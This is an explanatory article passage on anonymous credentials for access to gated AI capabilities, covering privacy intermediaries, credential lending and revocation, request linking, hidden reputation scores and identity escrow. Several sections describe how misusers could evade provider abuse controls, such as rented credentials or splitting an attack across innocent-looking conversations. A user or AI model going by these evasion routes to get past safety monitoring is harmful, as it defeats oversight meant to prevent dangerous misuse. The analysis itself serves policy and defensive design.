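No leading AI provider is known to accept anonymous credentials for its gated capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic still refuse digital IDs of any kind.

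| System | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | In use at Apple, Cloudflare, Chrome and Kagi |
| World ID | In use, with nearly 18 million people verified |
| EU identity wallet | Most countries will miss the December 24 deadline |
| Anonymous credits that providers can withdraw | Draft standards |
| Crapis and Buterin's AI credits | Proposal with a partial demonstration |

### Services that stand between the user and the model

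People who don't want to wait can use a privacy intermediary. The best known is Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo. It removes IP addresses and other identifying details before forwarding prompts, so OpenAI and Anthropic receive requests from DuckDuckGo instead of individuals. DuckDuckGo says the model providers have agreed to delete prompts and answers immediately.

Like an access reseller, Duck.ai sits between users and AI companies, but the companies have agreed to the arrangement and users know who runs it. Users still have to trust DuckDuckGo to discard their IP addresses and the providers to delete their prompts. A blind signature doesn't require this trust, because the issuer can't link the token to the user even if it tries.

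An intermediary also makes it harder to control dangerous capabilities. OpenAI can't ban an individual Duck.ai user, and Duck.ai probably can't offer Fable without an exemption from Anthropic's rule on keeping Fable prompts.

### Testing credentials against the five purposes

The table applies anonymous credentials to the five purposes of identification.

| Purpose | Does an anonymous credential work? | Main weakness |
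|---|---|---|
| Excluding people on a list | Yes, if the issuer checks the name first | Someone added to the list later keeps access until the credential expires |
| Making bans last | Yes, if each person has one fixed pseudonym per provider | A banned person can use another issuer |
| Linking one person's accounts | Yes, with the same kind of pseudonym | The provider can't compare accounts with other companies |
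| Tracing a request to a name | No | A third party would have to hold the name |
| Checking eligibility | Yes | Somebody has to issue a credential for the fact in question |

The two middle rows depend on whether the provider can link a user's requests, and these proposals differ on this. A personhood credential gives the provider one pseudonym for each user, with a full history of what that pseudonym has asked. Crapis and Buterin's credits prevent the provider from telling whether two requests came from the same person. A pseudonym suits a gated capability better, because the provider can look for suspicious patterns over several weeks without knowing the user's name. Unlinkable requests suit someone asking an ordinary chatbot about an illness.

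Proving eligibility anonymously works best for facts that a government already records, such as age. A university could vouch that someone works in a secure laboratory, but it would need software to issue credentials, and the provider would need to trust the university. Anonymous credentials don't protect the issuer's records. If Persona issued credentials and kept copies of passports, a thief could still steal those copies. A state wallet avoids this extra copy because the government already has the information.

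### Lending, selling and cancelling credentials

Identity checks already fail when people rent out their identities or sell verified accounts, and anonymity makes both safer for the seller. If an attacker uses a rented passport, police can question its owner, but the provider can't tell them who owns an anonymous credential. *LinkDID* (2023) says anonymity fundamentally conflicts with a ban on transfers. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and hand the account to a bot, at services that don't limit how often each credential can be used.

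To discourage lending, some designers have tied all of a person's credentials to a single secret, so that anyone who shares one shares them all. Others have bound credentials to a phone or to the owner's biometrics, approaches that *SoK* (2024) also describes. But people can lend a phone, as *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out.

Owners may even be able to let others use a credential without giving up their secret. *Liquefaction* (2024), a collaboration between researchers and the company Flashbots, showed that the owner of a supposedly non-transferable blockchain token could sell it by placing the key under rules that let somebody else use it. The same approach might let people rent out an identity credential for a single use.

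Usage limits don't stop people from renting out their credentials, but they limit how much each person can offer. If a credential gives its owner only one pseudonym per provider, an owner who rents it out can't use that provider under a separate pseudonym, and loses access if the renter misbehaves. This doesn't deter owners who never wanted to use the service themselves, such as someone with no interest in Claude.

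Cancelling an anonymous credential is also difficult. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a website can't take back simple tokens that a particular user has already received. If an attacker gets 1,000 tokens and sends a dangerous prompt with the first one, the provider can refuse that prompt but can't identify the other 999. It has to either wait for them to expire or cancel everyone's tokens.

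*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies credits that a provider can withdraw. The user hands in the whole credential with each request and gets a new one back unless the request breaks the rules. A credential can support only one request at a time, which would slow down a coding agent that sends several at once. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring this method for limiting AI agents.

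### How anonymous users can still be recognised

A blind signature protects the user even when the issuer and the provider share all their records, but they may still learn something from timing. If a user gets a token at 9:00 and the provider receives one at 9:01, it is probably the same token. Porcelli proposes that the user's software collect tokens well in advance. An issuer could also identify people by signing each person's tokens with a different key, so the software should accept only a key that the issuer has published for everyone.

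It is harder to keep people anonymous when few are eligible. Millions of people can prove that they are over 18, but perhaps only 30 could prove that they work on a particular family of viruses in a secure laboratory. A specialised prompt might identify which of those scientists wrote it, even if the cryptography works.

Prompts are the main weakness for everyone else too. Even when people leave out their names, software can sometimes recognise their writing style. Each request in a conversation usually includes the earlier messages, so the provider can link the requests regardless of which tokens come with them. It can link requests from a coding agent in the same way if the agent keeps sending the same project.

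In a reply to Crapis and Buterin, a former Hugging Face engineer added that a provider can also measure the length of each answer and how long it took to produce. Over many requests, these measurements could be enough to link the ones that came from the same user. Another participant defended the proposal by comparing it to encrypted web connections, which are useful even though websites have other ways to track visitors. That is a fair defence of hiding who paid, but hiding the payer doesn't help someone whose prompt contains their name.

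### What a provider loses when it can't link requests

The better these systems work, the less a provider can learn about misuse. A provider that can't link conversations will miss an attack split across several innocent-looking ones. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft internet standard, acknowledges that abuse controls can't work with anonymous access if they depend on knowing the abuser's identity.

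A hidden score could restore some of this memory. Mozilla, Cloudflare and the makers of Chrome are working on a system called PACT, in which a website can raise or lower a score inside the user's credential but can check only whether the score is high enough, not its value. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, have drafted a more detailed version.

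An AI provider could take a few points off a user's score for each slightly suspicious conversation and withdraw access after enough of them. This might catch someone who splits an attack across conversations, but it would also catch security professionals, who routinely ask questions that look suspicious. Nobody could review the earlier conversations together to tell the two apart.

### Identity escrow

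Identity escrow would let a provider trace a request to a name in exceptional cases. The user encrypts their name so that only an outside party can read it, and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the encrypted name is the one the issuer checked. The provider stores the encrypted name with the user's requests. If a request turns out to be part of an attack, the provider asks the outside party to decrypt the name.

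*Authentication Without Identification using Anonymous Credential System* (2009) gives this job to a "revocation manager". In *An Anonymous Trust-Marking Scheme on Blockchain Systems* (2020), a chosen auditor can trace a user but can't falsify the result, so a dishonest one couldn't frame somebody.

Crapis and Buterin's scheme exposes cheats without anyone holding a key, but it works only because a computer can tell with certainty that someone has used a ticket twice. It takes judgement to tell whether a prompt is part of an attack, so a person or an institution has to decide when to open a record.

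Escrow makes some searches harder than they are with ordinary verified accounts. The key holder can identify the author of one suspicious prompt by opening one record, but might have to open every record the provider has to find everything a particular journalist has asked. The key still makes that larger search possible. A thief who stole the key and the provider's records could name every user at once, including people who stopped using the service years ago. A government could demand the same access in secret.

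Splitting the key reduces this danger. If five organisations in different countries each held a part and any three had to agree, one corrupt employee or one court order would not be enough to use the key. Needing three parts would also slow down an urgent investigation, and governments that cooperate could still obtain them.

Escrow also fails against the people it is most needed for. A careful attacker would use a rented or stolen credential, so the record would contain the name of the credential's owner, while honest users would still have their own names recorded.
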